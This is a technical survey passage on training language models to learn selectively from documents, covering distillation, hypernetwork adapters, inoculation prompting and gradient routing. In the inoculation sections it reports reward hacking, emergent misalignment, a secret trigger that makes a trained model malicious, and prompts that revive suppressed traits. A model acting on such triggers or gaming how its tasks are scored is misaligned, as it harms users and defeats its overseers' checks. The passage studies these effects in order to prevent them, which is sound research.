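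With unrelated facts the effect is probably small, because knowing Olsen's position doesn't help to predict where Angola is. It could be much larger when permitted content follows from excluded content. Suppose a nurse on one of the clinic's calls says that the usual dose has not brought the fever down, names the dose, and then says she is calling the surgeon. If the dose is masked only in the loss, the model still learns to predict the escalation from a context that contains the dose, and some of what it learns may depend on that context. A patient who later reports a fever without mentioning a dose might then get a weaker recommendation to see the surgeon than the transcript supports. Permitted words can also reveal excluded content. If the nurse adds "so double it tonight" and the labeller misses the phrase because it contains no number, the model learns a dosing instruction.

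An engineer could delete the excluded words or stop later tokens from attending to them. Either method removes the words' influence, but may also make the remaining text lose its meaning. Lin and colleagues filter through the loss partly because deleting noisy tokens might change what a text means. To measure how much the excluded words still influence a model when they are only masked in the loss, a tester would have to train one copy with the masked words in place and another with them deleted, then test both with the same probes.

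### Rewriting the document

Rewriting avoids this problem if the new text makes sense without the excluded content. For the nurse's call, a rewriter could produce "If a fever persists despite treatment, the nurse contacts the surgeon". For the three-fact document, it could write that Angola is in Antarctica, that Angola shares a continent with the South Pole, and that a traveller from Kenya to Angola leaves Africa. Ordinary fine-tuning on these sentences does not train the model to predict "quarterback" or to predict other tokens from a context that contains it.

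SEAL (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025, *Self-Adapting Language Models*) is the best worked example of a model that writes its own training text. The model reads a passage and a request to list implications "derived directly or indirectly from the content". Its output, called a self-edit, becomes the training text for a LoRA adapter. The updated model then answers questions about the passage without the passage in its prompt.

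The researchers use reinforcement learning to train the model to write self-edits that work well as training text. For each of 50 passages, the model writes five self-edits. The researchers train a separate adapter on each one, with three random seeds, and measure how well the resulting models answer the questions. They then fine-tune the original model on the best self-edit for each passage. Scoring a self-edit requires training on it, so each round takes 750 small training runs and about six hours on two H100 processors. The researchers ran two rounds in total. More common reinforcement-learning algorithms were unstable.

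The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B and passages from SQuAD, a set of Wikipedia paragraphs with questions. In one setting the model learned a single passage at a time, and in the other it learned 200 passages in one run.

| Training text | Correct answers, one passage | Correct answers, 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and implications from the untrained model | 39.7% | 41.0% |
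| Passage and implications from GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Rewording the request improved the score at least as much as reinforcement learning did. When Zweiger and colleagues asked the untrained model to rewrite the passage in several ways instead of listing its implications, it scored 49.4%, higher than the trained model with the original request. Two rounds of training then raised this to 55.6%. An engineer who wanted an instructed rewriter could therefore start with a good prompt and no reinforcement learning.

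For selective learning, the second row of the table matters as much as the last. Training on a single raw passage taught the model almost nothing it could use to answer questions, while training on restatements taught it a good deal. A rewriter that carelessly includes an excluded fact may therefore do more harm than the original sentence would have, especially if it states the fact in five different ways. But the self-edit is ordinary text, so a person or another program can check it for dosing before training starts, whereas the trained weights can't be read in the same way.

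SEAL's prompt has no place for a learning instruction, such as one to exclude a topic. Its reward counts only correct answers about the passage, so a self-edit scores better the more of the passage it teaches. Adding "leave out anything about sports" to the prompt would be easy, but the trained writer might follow it less well than the original model, because its training rewarded complete coverage. A suitable reward would also have to include questions about Olsen and the e-Reader, and give credit when the updated model answered them as it had before the update. Zweiger and colleagues did not test SEAL with such an instruction and reward.

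An exclusion would also require knowing exactly what goes into the training set. Zweiger and colleagues present the self-edit as a replacement for the passage in their introduction, but in their list of comparison systems they describe SEAL as training on the passage together with the implications. The difference may have little effect on their scores, but it would determine whether an exclusion works, because training on the original passage would put every excluded sentence back into the loss.

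A model updated with SEAL can also lose what it learned earlier. When the researchers updated one model on a sequence of passages and retested it on the earlier ones after each step, its scores on those passages declined gradually but did not collapse. They had not trained it to retain old material. If a clinic updates its model after every call, the model could therefore lose permitted content through later, unrelated updates. Filtering the text would not prevent this, because it only controls what each update contains.

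Another experiment with SEAL combined rewriting and token weighting. The model wrote a short configuration file for a set of visual puzzles, choosing how to vary the examples, how fast to train, and whether to compute the loss on all tokens or only the answer tokens. Training on these choices raised the success rate from 20% to 72.5% on eight selected puzzles with five attempts each. This shows that a language model can learn to choose a mask for its own training, but the model had only two masks to choose from, and following a learning instruction would require a mask made for each document.

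### Distilling a reader that has the instruction

Context distillation relies on models following instructions much better in a prompt than during training. One copy of the model, the teacher, reads some text in its prompt and answers questions. Another copy, the student, gets only the questions and trains until its answers match the teacher's.

In the usual form of the method, the text is a document or a system prompt. If it consists of a learning instruction I and a document D, the objective is

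minimise over θ′: E_q [ KL( p_θ(y | I, D, q) ‖ p_θ′(y | q) ) ]

Here q is a training question, y is an answer, θ are the frozen weights of the teacher, and θ′ are the student's weights, which start out equal to θ. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions:

KL(p ‖ s) = Σ_y p(y) log( p(y) / s(y) )

The divergence is zero when the student's distribution s equals the teacher's distribution p, and it grows when the student gives a low probability to answers that the teacher often gives. The term to the right of the double bar includes the question but not the instruction or the document, so the student has to answer from the question alone, as it will in use.

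With a teacher that obeys the continents instruction, the four probes from the opening example become training targets:

| Question | Teacher's answer | What the student has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Which continent is Angola in? | Antarctica | Its answer, from Africa |
| What position does Jesper Olsen play? | Midfielder | Nothing |
| Which company makes the Nintendo e-Reader? | Nintendo | Nothing |
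| Which continent is Kenya in? | Africa | Nothing |

If the teacher answers about Olsen exactly as if it had never read the document, then p_θ(y | I, D, q) equals p_θ(y | q), and the divergence is zero before training starts. The question about Olsen then affects the training only if training on Angola changes the student's answer, and its effect is to pull that answer back, which is very close to the definition of selectivity.

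The main weakness of this method is that the student copies the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher says "quarterback" 30% of the time despite the instruction, the divergence is smallest when the student does the same, so the loss doesn't penalize the error. Training then moves the leak from a prompt, which an operator can edit, into the weights. If the teacher instead replies that it has been told to disregard Olsen's position, the student learns to refuse a question that it used to answer correctly. The teacher may also follow the instruction only when asked directly. For example, it may answer "midfielder" when asked for Olsen's position but "American football" when asked for his sport.

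The choice of questions also limits the method. The student never reads the document, so "quarterback" can reach it only through a question or an answer. If no question asks about Olsen, the student probably won't learn the falsehood, but no training target preserves its existing answer about him as other weights change. Questions about Kenya matter for the same reason. The student also won't learn permitted content that no question covers. The program that writes the questions reads the document, so it has to avoid wording such as "Which team did the quarterback Jesper Olsen play for?", which gives the student the excluded claim.

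In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) measured how the number of generated questions affects ordinary distillation, with no instruction. On 100 examples from SQuAD, they measured the overlap between the student's answers and the reference answers, and divided it by the overlap for a model that could read the passage. This relative score was 0.506 with 20 generated questions per passage, 0.601 with 50 and 0.650 with 100. It rose to 0.988 when the student trained on the test question itself, which no real user could arrange. The method can therefore transfer an answer almost perfectly when it trains on the right question, and most of the shortfall arises because the generated questions don't cover the test question.

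An engineer can make the teacher's job easier by sorting the questions first. For a question about permitted content, the teacher reads the document. For any other question it reads nothing, so its answer can't contain the excluded fact:

- permitted: target p_θ(y | D, q)
- all others: target p_θ(y | q)

The teacher then no longer has to answer as if it hadn't read the excluded content. But a classifier has to apply the instruction to each question, and the answers to permitted questions have to be checked for passing mentions of excluded content. *Doc-to-LoRA* doesn't test distillation under a learn-or-ignore instruction, either with this variant or with an instructed teacher.

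### Generating the adapter in one pass

Distilling each document separately is slow. A single SQuAD passage took more than ten minutes with 100 generated questions. Doc-to-LoRA replaces this process with a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. The hypernetwork reads a document once and produces a LoRA adapter, which lets the fixed language model answer questions about the document without having it in the prompt.

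The frozen language model processes the document, and the hypernetwork takes as input the hidden states that enter each layer. A small set of learned vectors, eight in the main experiments, attends to these states. Each of the eight results becomes one row of the adapter's matrix A and one column of B, so the adapter has rank 8 however long the text is. But the system cuts a very long document into chunks, makes an adapter for each, and joins them into one adapter of higher rank.

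To train the hypernetwork, Charakorn and colleagues used the distillation objective across millions of documents at once. If c is a document and H_φ(c) is the adapter made from it, the objective is

minimise over φ: E_c E_q [ KL( p_θ(y | c, q) ‖ p_(θ+H_φ(c))(y | q) ) ]

Training changes only φ, the parameters of the hypernetwork. The data came from about 3.2 million web texts and reading passages. A larger model wrote ten questions for each web text, and the language model answered them with the text in its prompt. Training the hypernetwork for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, took about five days on eight H200 processors. Every new language model needs its own hypernetwork.

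| Method (100 SQuAD examples) | Score relative to reading the passage | Seconds per passage |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation on the test question | 0.988 | 8.8 |
| Doc-to-LoRA | 0.866 | 0.09 |
| Distillation on 100 generated questions | 0.650 | 631 |
| Distillation on 20 generated questions | 0.506 | 129 |

On a larger sample from SQuAD, Doc-to-LoRA reached about 82% of the score of a model with the passage in its prompt. On longer documents, the figure ranged from about 85% on one set of questions to about half on two others. In an artificial test with a four-digit number hidden in filler text, the model with the adapter gave the correct number almost every time for texts of up to 40,000 tokens. The language model itself can read only 8,000 tokens, and the hypernetwork had trained on texts of no more than 256 tokens.

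None of these tests included an instruction to ignore something, but one result is relevant to what would happen if they had. Charakorn and colleagues gave the hypernetwork text unrelated to the questions, to test whether the resulting adapter would disrupt the model's existing knowledge. With an adapter made from the sentence "You are a useful assistant", the model scored 0.096 on SQuAD questions, compared with 0.201 for the plain model with the same sentence in its prompt. An adapter made from a book chapter lowered the score from 0.175 to 0.126. Ordinary distillation on ten questions did not cause this kind of drop. The researchers suspect that the hypernetwork learned to treat every question as being about the document, because every training question was, and they suggest adding irrelevant questions to the training data.

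This weakness is more serious when a learning instruction excludes some content. After an update, the model should answer all questions about that content as it did before, but Doc-to-LoRA was not trained to leave answers unchanged. In ordinary distillation, the student can learn "quarterback" only from the teacher's answers. The hypernetwork reads the entire document, and its training rewards it for carrying over whatever a question might ask about. It would therefore have to learn to leave out the excluded content.

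The hypernetwork accepts any text, so a user could put "learn only the facts about continents" above the document. One experiment suggests that the adapter might convey some of this instruction. Charakorn and colleagues made the adapter from a question instead of a passage and gave the language model only the passage. The output contained much of the right answer, with a recall of 0.587 against 0.185 for a model without the passage, but it was so wordy that precision fell to 0.044. An adapter can evidently convey a request, if crudely, but a learning instruction also has to change what the hypernetwork takes from the rest of the text.

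An engineer could train the hypernetwork to follow instructions about what to exclude by pairing each training document with many different instructions and including questions about the excluded parts, with the answers the model gave before the update as targets. The instruction would also have to be copied into every chunk, because Doc-to-LoRA processes each chunk separately. If it appeared only at the top of a long transcript, it would reach only the first chunk, and the hypernetwork would convert the others as if the user had given no instruction.

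### Later adapter generators

Other systems from 2026 improve on parts of this design. Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Encode Once, Answer Many*, generate the adapter for all layers together, so that the weights for one layer can depend on those for another. Their system, CLIK, outperforms earlier generators on questions about documents but still falls short of a model that reads the text. It is also trained by distillation, and the teacher's prompt contains the document and the question but no learning instruction, so the combination is untested here too.

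Devine and colleagues' Internalizer generates adapters for DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, about twenty times as many as any earlier target. Most of Internalizer's hypernetwork doesn't depend on the target language model. The team trained this shared part with little compute on models of one to three billion parameters, then fitted thin input and output layers to DeepSeek v4 Flash. The fitting still took about three days on 64 H200 processors.

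The training task was to reproduce a document word for word from its adapter. On unseen documents of up to 4,096 tokens, the adapted model predicted 84.9% of tokens correctly, against 63.4% for the model without an adapter. In both cases the model was given the true preceding text at every step, so the results don't mean it could recite 85% of a document unaided. At 8,192 tokens, beyond the lengths in training, the advantage nearly disappeared, and at 16,384 the adapter made predictions much worse.

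Verbatim reproduction is the opposite of selective learning, because an adapter made from the three-fact document succeeds only if it yields "quarterback" and "Honda" along with "Antarctica". Devine and colleagues chose the task because there is no basis for preferring some tokens to others before anyone has specified a use. They expect later fine-tuning to emphasise the tokens that a task needs and disregard the rest. They have not yet reported such fine-tuning, so a learning instruction is untested in this system as well. The order of training could also matter, because a hypernetwork that starts by storing everything might later satisfy an instruction by keeping the excluded content in the adapter and not using it. Probes of its answers would not reveal this.

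vSFT, a system by Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), comes closer to plain-language control, though its instructions concern actions and not documents. An agent attempts a task such as finding an object in a simulated household. If it fails, a supervising model reads the record of the attempt and writes down a reusable skill and a diagnosis of the mistake. A hypernetwork turns these notes, together with the system prompt and some examples, into a LoRA adapter, and the agent tries again with only the task and its current attempt in the prompt. With Qwen3-4B as the agent, the success rate on the household tasks was 8.7% higher than with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, and 13.9% higher than with Reflexion, which keeps such notes in the prompt.

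Wen and colleagues also found that agents often failed to follow notes in their prompts, the same problem as a teacher that doesn't follow its instructions. They trained the hypernetwork to reproduce the actions of an agent that had the notes in its prompt, using only its successful attempts. An engineer distilling an instructed reader could work around the problem the same way, by probing the teacher on excluded content and discarding every answer that leaked it. The remaining targets would be better than the teacher's average behaviour, but discarding the failures could also remove the hardest questions from the training set.

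In vSFT, the hypernetwork computes each adapter afresh from the current list of notes, and the new adapter replaces the last one. If an operator deletes a note and reruns the hypernetwork, that note therefore has no influence on the new adapter. Similarly, if a rewriter removes the lines about Olsen and Honda from a document before the hypernetwork reads it, the adapter should not contain that information, provided the rewritten text doesn't hint at it. This would not require changing Doc-to-LoRA or using a teacher that obeys exclusions. Researchers would still need to test the rewriter and check for the interference that Charakorn and colleagues found, because an adapter made from perfectly filtered text could still disturb the answer about Olsen.

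## Keeping unwanted traits and knowledge out of the shared weights

A program can cut old doses out of a transcript before training, though it may miss some. It can't cut the technical tone out of the clinic's protocols, because the sentences written in that tone also contain the billing facts. Two kinds of method train on such mixed text but try to keep the unwanted part out of the deployed model. In one, a prompt or an extra component produces the unwanted part during training, so the shared weights change less to fit it. In the other, the model learns the unwanted part in parameters that an engineer later switches off.

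### Conditional fine-tuning

A model fine-tuned on medical textbooks learns medical facts, but it also starts to expect medicine everywhere. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Conditional Language Learning with Context*, tried to keep the facts and avoid the expectation. Suppose every document x in a collection has a property c that a reader can tell from the text, such as being about medicine. The probability of a document then splits into two factors:

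p(x) = p(x | c) p(c)

For N documents, the average log-probability is

(1/N) Σ_i log p(x_i | c) + log p(c)

Ordinary fine-tuning tends to raise p(c) early because doing so improves the fit to every document at once. The facts are mostly in the other term. Completing "There are two types of bones" requires some knowledge of anatomy, but the model can have that knowledge without assigning most of its probability to texts about anatomy.

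Zhang and colleagues trained on p(x | c) alone by putting the sentence "Following is an excerpt from a medical textbook" before each document and excluding that sentence from the loss. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on 18 medical textbooks, about 26 million tokens, then used the model without the sentence. They then measured the probabilities the model assigned to topic words after "The text is about". Ordinary fine-tuning made the medical topic more likely and other topics less likely, while conditional fine-tuning left these probabilities nearly unchanged. With conditional fine-tuning, the model still learned the medical knowledge, and its loss on general web text barely changed. Ordinary fine-tuning raised that loss for the first few words.

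A random string of letters and digits worked about as well as the sentence. Before training, the string made medical words less likely and technological ones more likely. After training, it made the model strongly favour medical words. The model had learned to predict medical words after that string, which users of the deployed model would never type.

This doesn't contradict the earlier disclaimer experiments, where a fixed prefix failed to stop the model from learning false claims. Conditional fine-tuning is meant to let the model learn facts, and the prefix absorbs only a property that all the documents share. It might therefore help the clinic's model learn from the protocols without picking up their tone, but it would not stop the model from learning a dose stated in them.

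### Asking for the unwanted trait

To keep a model from learning an unwanted trait, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, put a request for that trait, such as "You always speak in Spanish", before each training example and remove it when they test the model. They argue that because the request already makes the trait likely, the examples are easier for the model to predict, so training changes the weights less.

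In the toy case, one training step with an instruction that initially had no influence raised the probability of the excluded fact in later questions from 0.10 to 0.21. Suppose the prompt instead asks for the fact and already raises its logit from −2.2 to 2.2, a probability of 0.90. The gradient is then p − 1 = −0.1, so one step adds only 0.1 to w and raises the probability without the prompt from 0.10 to 0.11. If training continued until the model gave the fact with probability 0.99 under the prompt, the probability without it would be 0.27, compared with 0.77 for the instruction that initially had no influence.

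*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) defines a score for this effect. For a response y to an input x, it compares the original model's log-probabilities with and without the added prompt s:

A = log p(y | x, s) − log p(y | x)

In the toy case, A is log 0.90 − log 0.10, or 2.2. The higher the score on examples of the unwanted trait, the less of the trait remains for training to add to the weights.

An inoculation prompt requests the trait, whereas a learning instruction forbids it, and this difference can reverse the effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prompt tells the model not to call Olsen a quarterback, and the model obeys, lowering the logit to −4.4. The score is then about −2.1, because the document has become more surprising. One training step raises the probability without the prompt to 0.23, and training until the probability with the prompt is 0.99 raises it to 0.91. In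 this calculation, an instruction that the model obeys does more harm than one it ignores. So a user's "do not learn the doses" would probably need to be reworded as a request for the doses before it could be used as an inoculation prompt.

### What the prompt keeps out

Tan and colleagues tested the method on two traits that always occur together. They rewrote the answers to simple mathematics problems in capitalised Spanish, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 of them. One version of the training data included a prompt to answer in Spanish, and another included a prompt to answer in capitals. They then tested the model on questions outside the training set, using a neutral prompt to be concise.

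| Training prompt | Answers in capitalised English | Answers in ordinary Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2% | 0% |
| Asks for Spanish | 75% | 0% |
| Asks for capitals | 0% | 96% |

The model in the first row mostly showed both traits at once. The other two learned the trait that the prompt had left out, although neither had seen an example of it alone. But the result depended on the test prompt. Without the request to be concise, the model in the second row gave capitalised English only 35% of the time. In a similar experiment, asking for Spanish also weakened GPT-4.1's learning of capitals.

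The two traits don't have to appear in the same examples. When half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French, ordinary fine-tuning produced a model that answered in Spanish about 60% of the time. When Tan and colleagues added a request for Spanish to only the Spanish examples, the trained model reliably answered in French.

They also applied the method to emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on something narrow, such as insecure code, becomes broadly harmful and may express hostility to humans. Training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced this misalignment for insecure code and two other datasets. The models still wrote insecure code, so the prompt had blocked the general malice but not the specific habit. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues found that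 inoculation cut emergent misalignment by 75–90% in a production setting, where a model had learned to exploit flaws in how its training tasks were scored.

The trainer doesn't always need to find the bad examples. Tan and colleagues built a dataset of 6,000 insecure code examples, each requested with a secret trigger, and 6,000 secure ones requested without it. A model trained on this data became misaligned whenever the trigger appeared. They prevented most of this misalignment with a prompt describing an assistant that is malicious only when the user's message contains an unusual token. The prompt didn't identify the trigger, but the trainer still had to suspect that one existed.

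### Why the prompt works

There are two possible explanations. The prompt may make the unwanted trait less surprising, as Tan and colleagues propose. Or the model may link whatever it learns to a fixed piece of text, as it did with the random string, and then appear free of the trait because the test omits that text.

An experiment with invented associations supports the first explanation. Tan and colleagues taught a model to speak German under the prompt "You are Alice" and Spanish under "You are Bob". They then trained it on more German answers using the Alice prompt, and it still spoke Spanish under the Bob prompt. When they skipped the first stage, the model switched to German under the Bob prompt. The Alice prompt therefore kept German from spreading only if the model had already learned to associate Alice with German. The effect was weaker in a related version in which Alice spoke in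 capitals.

A prompt about writing code prevented emergent misalignment when it mentioned subtle errors in the code, but a nearly identical prompt that didn't mention errors failed to prevent it. Small changes in wording also mattered. Prompts containing "malicious" brought misaligned answers close to zero, while "You are evil" was much less effective.

A prompt's meaning doesn't fully explain whether it works as an inoculation. In one test, a model prompted to love owls generated about 30,000 lists of numbers, and another model trained on those lists named the owl as its favourite animal 25% of the time, up from 10%. A training prompt about loving owls prevented the increase, and so did one about hating them, but one about loving birds did not. Tan and colleagues suspect that the training had made the word "owl" more prominent and that any mention of it was enough to prevent the increase.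 A negative instruction could therefore sometimes work as an inoculation by accident.

*Shifting the Gradient* (2026) found that drawing the prompt at random from a larger set of requests for the same trait gave weaker protection than drawing it from a smaller set. This would be expected if part of the effect comes from linking the trait to a fixed text. Learning instructions could have the same weakness, because users would phrase them in many ways.

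### Prompts that bring the trait back

If the model has linked a trait to the training prompt, a similar prompt may bring the trait back. Tan and colleagues found that models inoculated against emergent misalignment gave misaligned answers again when prompted with "You are evil" and, more surprisingly, with "You write secure code".

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports a different case, in which the training data lead a model to identify itself as Hitler. The inoculation prompt told the model to answer personal questions as a well-known person of the 20th century might. The inoculated models never identified as Hitler without a system prompt, but they did so 90% of the time with the inoculation prompt, and slight paraphrases of it also produced high rates. Their general misalignment was 2% without a system prompt, compared with 11% for models that had no inoculation, but it rose to 13%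 under some test prompts. Testing only without a system prompt would have missed both the Hitler identification and the rise in misalignment.

Testing more paraphrases may not find every trigger. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the strongest triggers put the model in an internal state close to the one the training prompt produced. This similarity predicted a trigger's strength better than comparisons of the text alone.

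One remedy is to make the training prompt impossible to type. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) replaces the English request with a new token, which the researchers train on about a thousand pairs of answers with and without the trait. They delete the token's vector from the deployed model, and report better results than other inoculation methods. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested prompts built around another learned token and found that English synonyms for it often still produced misaligned behaviour. Prompts that negated the token often did too, though the strength of the effect varied widely between training runs. Removing the original trigger therefore doesn't necessarily remove others that lead to the same internal state.

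### Replacing the prompt with an adapter

Inoculation prompting also fails when no prompt can produce the trait. A safety-trained model may refuse to write hate speech, and no model can be talked into a skill it doesn't have. Riché and colleagues therefore replaced the prompt with a LoRA adapter, in three steps:

1. They train an inoculation adapter on examples of the unwanted trait alone.
2. They freeze this adapter, attach it to the model, and train a second adapter on data that show both the wanted and the unwanted trait.
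3. They discard the inoculation adapter and deploy the model with the second one.

In the notation used earlier for LoRA, a layer in the second step computes

y = Wx + B_I A_I x + B_T A_T x

Only B_T and A_T change during this step, and the deployed layer keeps Wx + B_T A_T x. The inoculation adapter can be trained on examples from a different source than the main training data. In one case, the researchers wanted a model to learn French from bad advice about extreme sports that they had translated into French. They trained the inoculation adapter on 5,000 ordinary chat questions whose answers another model had rewritten to be harmful. Adapters trained on matched data worked no better overall.

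The toy case suggests one weakness of a frozen adapter. It replaces v with a fixed number, so all the remaining change must go into w. If the adapter lifts the fact to 0.90 and training then takes it to 0.99, discarding the adapter leaves a probability of 0.55, worse than the 0.27 with a prompt. An adapter that reached 0.99 by itself would leave almost nothing to learn, and Riché and colleagues do think that adapters produce traits more strongly than prompts can. They also suggest that what the second adapter learns about the trait may depend on the first and stop working without it.

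They compared the method with inoculation prompting and three other approaches. *Preventative steering* adds a fixed vector to the model's hidden states during training. The vector is the difference between the model's average hidden states when it shows the trait and when it shows the opposite. Like an inoculation prompt, the vector supplies the trait during training, so the weights don't have to change to produce it.

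*Concept ablation* instead blocks the trait. The researchers look for directions in the hidden states that represent it, and another model judges which candidates are relevant. If the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors spanning these directions, training replaces each hidden state h with

h − QQᵀh

This removes the part of h that lies along those directions, so the adapter has to learn without using them. *KL regularisation* needs no description of the trait. It adds a penalty to the loss when the model's predictions on neutral text move away from those of the original:

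L = L_task + λ KL(p_new ‖ p_original)

The comparison covered nine pairs of traits. The researchers also tried two versions of the inoculation adapter with gates, which are small trained functions that turn the adapter up or down for each token. In the version with complementary gates, turning one adapter up turns the other down.

| Method | Average result over the nine pairs |
|---|---|
| Inoculation adapter | Strongest suppression, but the model learned less of the wanted trait than with a prompt or steering |
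| Gated adapter | Learned about as much of the wanted trait as with steering, with stronger suppression |
| Adapter with complementary gates | Learned about as much of the wanted trait as with ordinary fine-tuning, and suppressed the unwanted one about as well as steering |
| Inoculation prompt and preventative steering | Best of the older methods, behind the adapters |
| Concept ablation | Behind the prompt and steering |
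| KL regularisation | Worst overall |

The size of the adapters' advantage is uncertain because the confidence intervals are wide and the ranking varied between pairs. The test may have understated the advantage, since Riché and colleagues picked the best of several prompts for the older methods in four of the nine cases but used the first adapter they trained. They also deliberately chose pairs in which both traits spread beyond the training data. This puts KL regularisation at a disadvantage, because it limits how far any trait spreads, wanted or unwanted.

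In one experiment, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 70B on 50,000 French answers written in a cipher that the model could not produce on request. The answers contained no readable French words, but the researchers wanted the model to learn French and not the cipher. All three kinds of adapter achieved this, while the prompt failed to keep the cipher out. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data taught the model only poor French.

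Adapters without gates also left fewer triggers. Prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its structure or shared its keywords often revived the trait in models trained with that prompt, but in three cases Riché and colleagues found no such effect with the plain adapter. The complementary gates brought back some clear triggers. In an automated search, another model held 20 conversations with each system to try to provoke harmful behavior. It found nothing in the plain adapter's models that the original model didn't already do. The researchers call this weak evidence that the triggers are gone.

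### Sending gradients to parameters that can be removed

In the toy case, a model that followed the instruction would have put all of the change into v and left w unchanged. Gradient routing forces this result. The engineer blocks the gradient to w whenever the training text is unwanted, so only v changes, and then sets v to zero after training.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this with a mask m for each training example. If a is the output of some part of the network, they replace it with

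m·a + (1 − m)·stop(a)

The function "stop" returns its input unchanged but blocks the gradient. The expression therefore always equals a, and the model's predictions stay the same, but during the backward pass the gradient passes only where m is 1. By choosing the masks, an engineer can decide which parts of the network each example may change.

Cloud and colleagues remove knowledge by adding extra neurons to some layers, training the model from scratch while steering the updates from unwanted tokens mainly into those neurons, and then deleting the neurons. A little further training on wanted text repairs the damage from the deletion. They tested this on a small model trained on children's stories. The unwanted data was every story that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland, a fifth of the total. When they labelled only some of these stories as unwanted, the method removed the knowledge better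 than leaving the labelled stories out of training did.

This works because what the model learns from related unlabelled material tends to end up in the same part of the network as what it learns from the labelled examples, an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. In another model, they routed the gradients for the word "California" to a single dimension of the hidden states. After training, that dimension was also associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although they had not routed the gradients for those words.

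Absorption helps to remove a whole subject, but it could be a problem for a clinic that wants to exclude old doses and keep current ones. The two appear in very similar sentences, so knowledge of the current doses might also end up in the removable neurons, and deleting those neurons would then damage both. Cloud and colleagues did not test a distinction this fine.

### Selective Gradient Masking

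Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method and named their version Selective Gradient Masking. Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which pass information between tokens, and further units that process each token. The researchers reserve a few of both for unwanted content and use the rest for everything else. They then sort the training data into three groups:

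| Training data | While the model predicts | Which parameters change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled unwanted | All parameters are active | Reserved ones only |
| Labelled wanted | Reserved parameters are off | General ones only |
| Unlabelled | All parameters are active | Both |

The first row keeps unwanted content out of the general parameters. After training, the researchers set all the reserved parameters to zero. The second row prepares the model for this removal by making the general parameters handle wanted text without the reserved ones.

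Cloud and colleagues masked the gradients of the network's intermediate outputs. Shilov and colleagues compute every gradient normally, then discard those of the general parameters just before the update. Their method disturbs the rest of the training less and lets less unwanted content into those parameters.

They tested how wrong labels affect the removal of Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on English and Spanish stories. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 other units in each layer for Spanish, then moved a growing share of the Spanish stories into the unlabelled group, as if a classifier had missed them. When they only left out the labelled Spanish stories, the model learned a good deal of Spanish from even a few missed ones. With gradient masking, its Spanish improved much more slowly as the number of missed stories grew. The unlabelled Spanish mostly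 changed the reserved parameters, because these already held the model's knowledge of Spanish. Among models of 8 to 64 million parameters, less Spanish leaked into the shared weights of the larger ones, though all are tiny by current standards.

The method left the model's English somewhat worse than filtering did. In a larger test, which removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, gradient masking slowed the learning of general knowledge by 6%. But at any given level of general ability, the model had less knowledge of biology than models trained on filtered articles, even when the filter also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

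The removed knowledge was also hard to restore. Shilov and colleagues retrained the models on biology until they matched one that had never lost that knowledge. This took 92 million tokens after gradient masking, the same as after strict filtering. A model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts hidden states after training, needed only 13 million.

### Removable experts in a trained model

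Gradient routing and Selective Gradient Masking have to be used from the start of a model's training, so they can't help a clinic that begins with a trained model. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adapts the approach to trained models that have a mixture-of-experts design. Each layer of such a model has many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

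REX copies the experts that a model uses more for hazardous text than for general text, and weakens the originals. Further training on hazardous text then changes only the copies, while the model processes general text without them. Engineers can keep the copies for authorised users and delete them from the public version.

In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, deleting the new experts lowered the score on a hazardous-biology test by 48.4 points and changed the score on a general-knowledge test by less than 3. Some of the hazardous knowledge remained in the original parameters, so Jin and colleagues used a light version of RMU to remove it. When they then fine-tuned the models on 250 million tokens of ordinary data, the biology score rose from 32.4% to 42.8% with REX and from 44.1% to 78.3% with RMU alone, close to the original model's 83.2%.

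### From whole subjects to single facts

All of these methods fix the choice of what to exclude too early for instruction-controlled selective learning, because a trainer must make it while preparing the data. The clinic wants to give one instruction with today's transcript and another with tomorrow's. With these methods, a different exclusion would need a new prompt, adapter or set of labels, and then another round of training.

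The trainer also has to describe or label the unwanted part beforehand. If the labels are complete, it is easier to delete that part or give it zero weight in the loss. Routing is more useful when the labels are incomplete, and inoculation when the unwanted part is present in every sentence. Even then, an inoculation adapter needs examples that show the unwanted part alone. For the three-fact document, those would be the lines about Olsen and Honda, which a trainer who can identify them could just delete.

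Most tests of inoculation have involved traits such as a language, a writing style or a harmful tendency. Inoculating against a single fact is different because the prompt usually has to state the fact. Asking for "the doses in this transcript" doesn't make the model more likely to produce a particular number, and someone can include the number in the prompt only if they have already found it. The nearest evidence comes from Slocum and colleagues, who kept a falsehood out of a model's later answers by prompting it to pretend the falsehood was true. Their prompt stated the falsehood and worked reliably only in chats.

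*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) applies inoculation to knowledge. It trains a model to answer hazardous biology questions after a special marker and to refuse them without it, so the model refuses in normal use, when the marker is absent. A refusal would be the wrong result for the clinic. The answers also remain in the weights, linked to the marker.

Routing has removed a language and whole fields of knowledge, but the training data contained many examples of each. A single transcript may mention an old dose only once, which gives the reserved parameters little chance to specialise before training ends. For the clinic, routing is more promising as a way to keep out the tone of its protocols. A trainer can describe the tone in one sentence, the model can already produce it, and the same exclusion applies to every protocol.

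## Enforcing the instruction in stored text

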